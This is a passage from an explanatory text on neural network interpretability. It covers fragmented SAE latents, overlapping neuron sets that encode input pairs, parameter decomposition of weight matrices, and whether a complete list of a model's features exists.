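Learned directions can describe the same curve in pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Two or three are active at a time, and together they reproduce the curve closely. The directions aren't wrong, but someone reading ten labels might not realize that they describe one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax".

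Planes and curves handle combinations the same way directions do, since each feature has its own small set of dimensions. They can also shorten the list, since one curve replaces ten latents. Gurnee and colleagues say that finding these planes and curves is straightforward for a known quantity such as a character count but becomes hard for more complex concepts.

### Overlapping sets of neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, describe features as sets of neurons, which they find by examining the weights. One of their networks had 16 on-off inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The inputs formed eight pairs, and the output had to be on whenever both members of at least one pair were on. There were enough neurons for each pair to have its own, but training gave the pairs overlapping sets. Three of them were:

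| Pair of inputs | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| 9 and 13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| 5 and 12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

We can see how such sets work by simplifying the weights so that each neuron counts how many of its inputs are on, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If inputs 3 and 11 are on, six neurons output 1, for a total of 6. The other two pairs give totals of 4 and 5. If inputs 3 and 9 are on, only neurons 0 and 6 receive both, so the total is 2. Inputs 3 and 5 give a total of 3. So when two of these inputs are on, a threshold of 3.5 correctly shows whether they form a pair. Neuron 6 is on in all of these cases, so it can't show this by itself.

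The method becomes less reliable when more inputs are on. If inputs 3, 5 and 9 are on, no pair is complete, but the total is again 6. The trained network has additional neurons that help in such cases. They have negative output weights and respond when one member of a pair is on without the other.

The two inputs in a pair have nearly the same weights, apart from some differences in sign. Adler and colleagues therefore found the pairs without running the network. They ignored the signs and matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar. This recovered almost every pair whenever the network had been trained on enough examples to learn the task well.

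This approach avoids the combinatorial problem in small networks. There are 8,008 ways to choose six of 16 neurons, but a reader needs to know only the eight sets that the network uses. Each set is also close to being a direction, with equal weights on its neurons and zero on the rest. The method adds an account of how the network computes the feature.

The evidence comes from small networks, mostly with one hidden layer, that learned logical formulas or similarly simple tasks. Researchers know what every input to these networks means, but the inputs to a later layer of a deep network are themselves overlapping codes, so researchers would first have to decode the earlier layers. Adler and colleagues propose a way to do this but have only preliminary results.

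### Looking for units in the weights

Weights can also settle questions that activations leave open. Take an example with four colours and four shapes, and suppose that each has its own direction of length 1, all at right angles. The activation vector for a green square is the sum of two directions. An SAE could copy these vectors perfectly in two ways:

| Latents | Active for a green square | Sparsity penalty |
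|---|---|---|
| 8, one for each colour and each shape | "green" and "square", each with value 1 | 2λ |
| 16, one for each combination | "green square", with value √2 | about 1.41λ |

The penalty favours the 16 combinations. But if some neurons in the next layer respond only to colour and others only to shape, the eight separate features describe the model better. The 16 combinations are the better description if the next layer has a neuron for each one. The first layer's activations are identical in both cases, so the right description cannot be determined from those activations alone.

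Activations can also contain patterns from the data that the model never uses. Prieto and colleagues showed that arrangements like the weekday circle can arise from which words tend to occur together. Months also form a circle, but Llama doesn't add months by moving around it, so someone who had seen only the circle could easily have guessed the wrong algorithm.

Parameter decomposition therefore looks for units in the weights themselves. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the method splits a model's trained weights into components. For a single weight matrix W, this means writing

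W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₘ.

The simplest kind of component reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another. There are infinitely many ways to split a weight matrix into such components, so researchers need a rule for choosing one, such as requiring that only a few components matter for any given input. The 2026 experiment that split a small language model's weights is encouraging because the number of components in use hardly depended on how many were available.

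A list of components would again be far shorter than a list of their combinations. But, as Olah pointed out, the meaning of a weight depends on what the activations it connects represent. Researchers would still have to study activations to label the components, and intervene on the components to check the labels. Shi and colleagues argue that, whatever the method, the strongest claims about a feature require changing it and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

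### Is there a complete list to find?

All of these proposals assume that a model consists of units that someone could eventually list and describe. Some interpretability researchers accept that models represent many features as directions, but doubt that everything a model computes consists of such features, each with a meaning that people can state.

One reason is that concepts have no natural level of detail. "Dog" could be one feature, or one feature for each breed, or one for each breed in each kind of text. A larger SAE can keep splitting features until it has a latent for every training example, and that complete list would explain nothing.

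Some units also make sense only as part of a calculation. When Llama works out which month is six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 as an intermediate step, though 14 appears in neither the question nor the answer. A researcher who labelled the unit for 14 by looking at the texts that activate it might never find out what it does. There could be many such intermediate results, and the same unit might play different roles in different calculations.

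A system can also act on knowledge that it doesn't store anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because it has searched through thousands of possible continuations. Its choice is evidence that the move is good, but the program may not contain any single number that represents the reason. Explaining the choice would require describing the search. It is unclear how much of what language models do is like this.

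These doubts don't depend on the number of activation patterns, and would apply even to a layer with ten neurons if its parts had no separate meanings. They also don't show that the directions found so far are mistaken. An incomplete list of directions can still show that a model represents something, though we would need a complete list to show that it doesn't.
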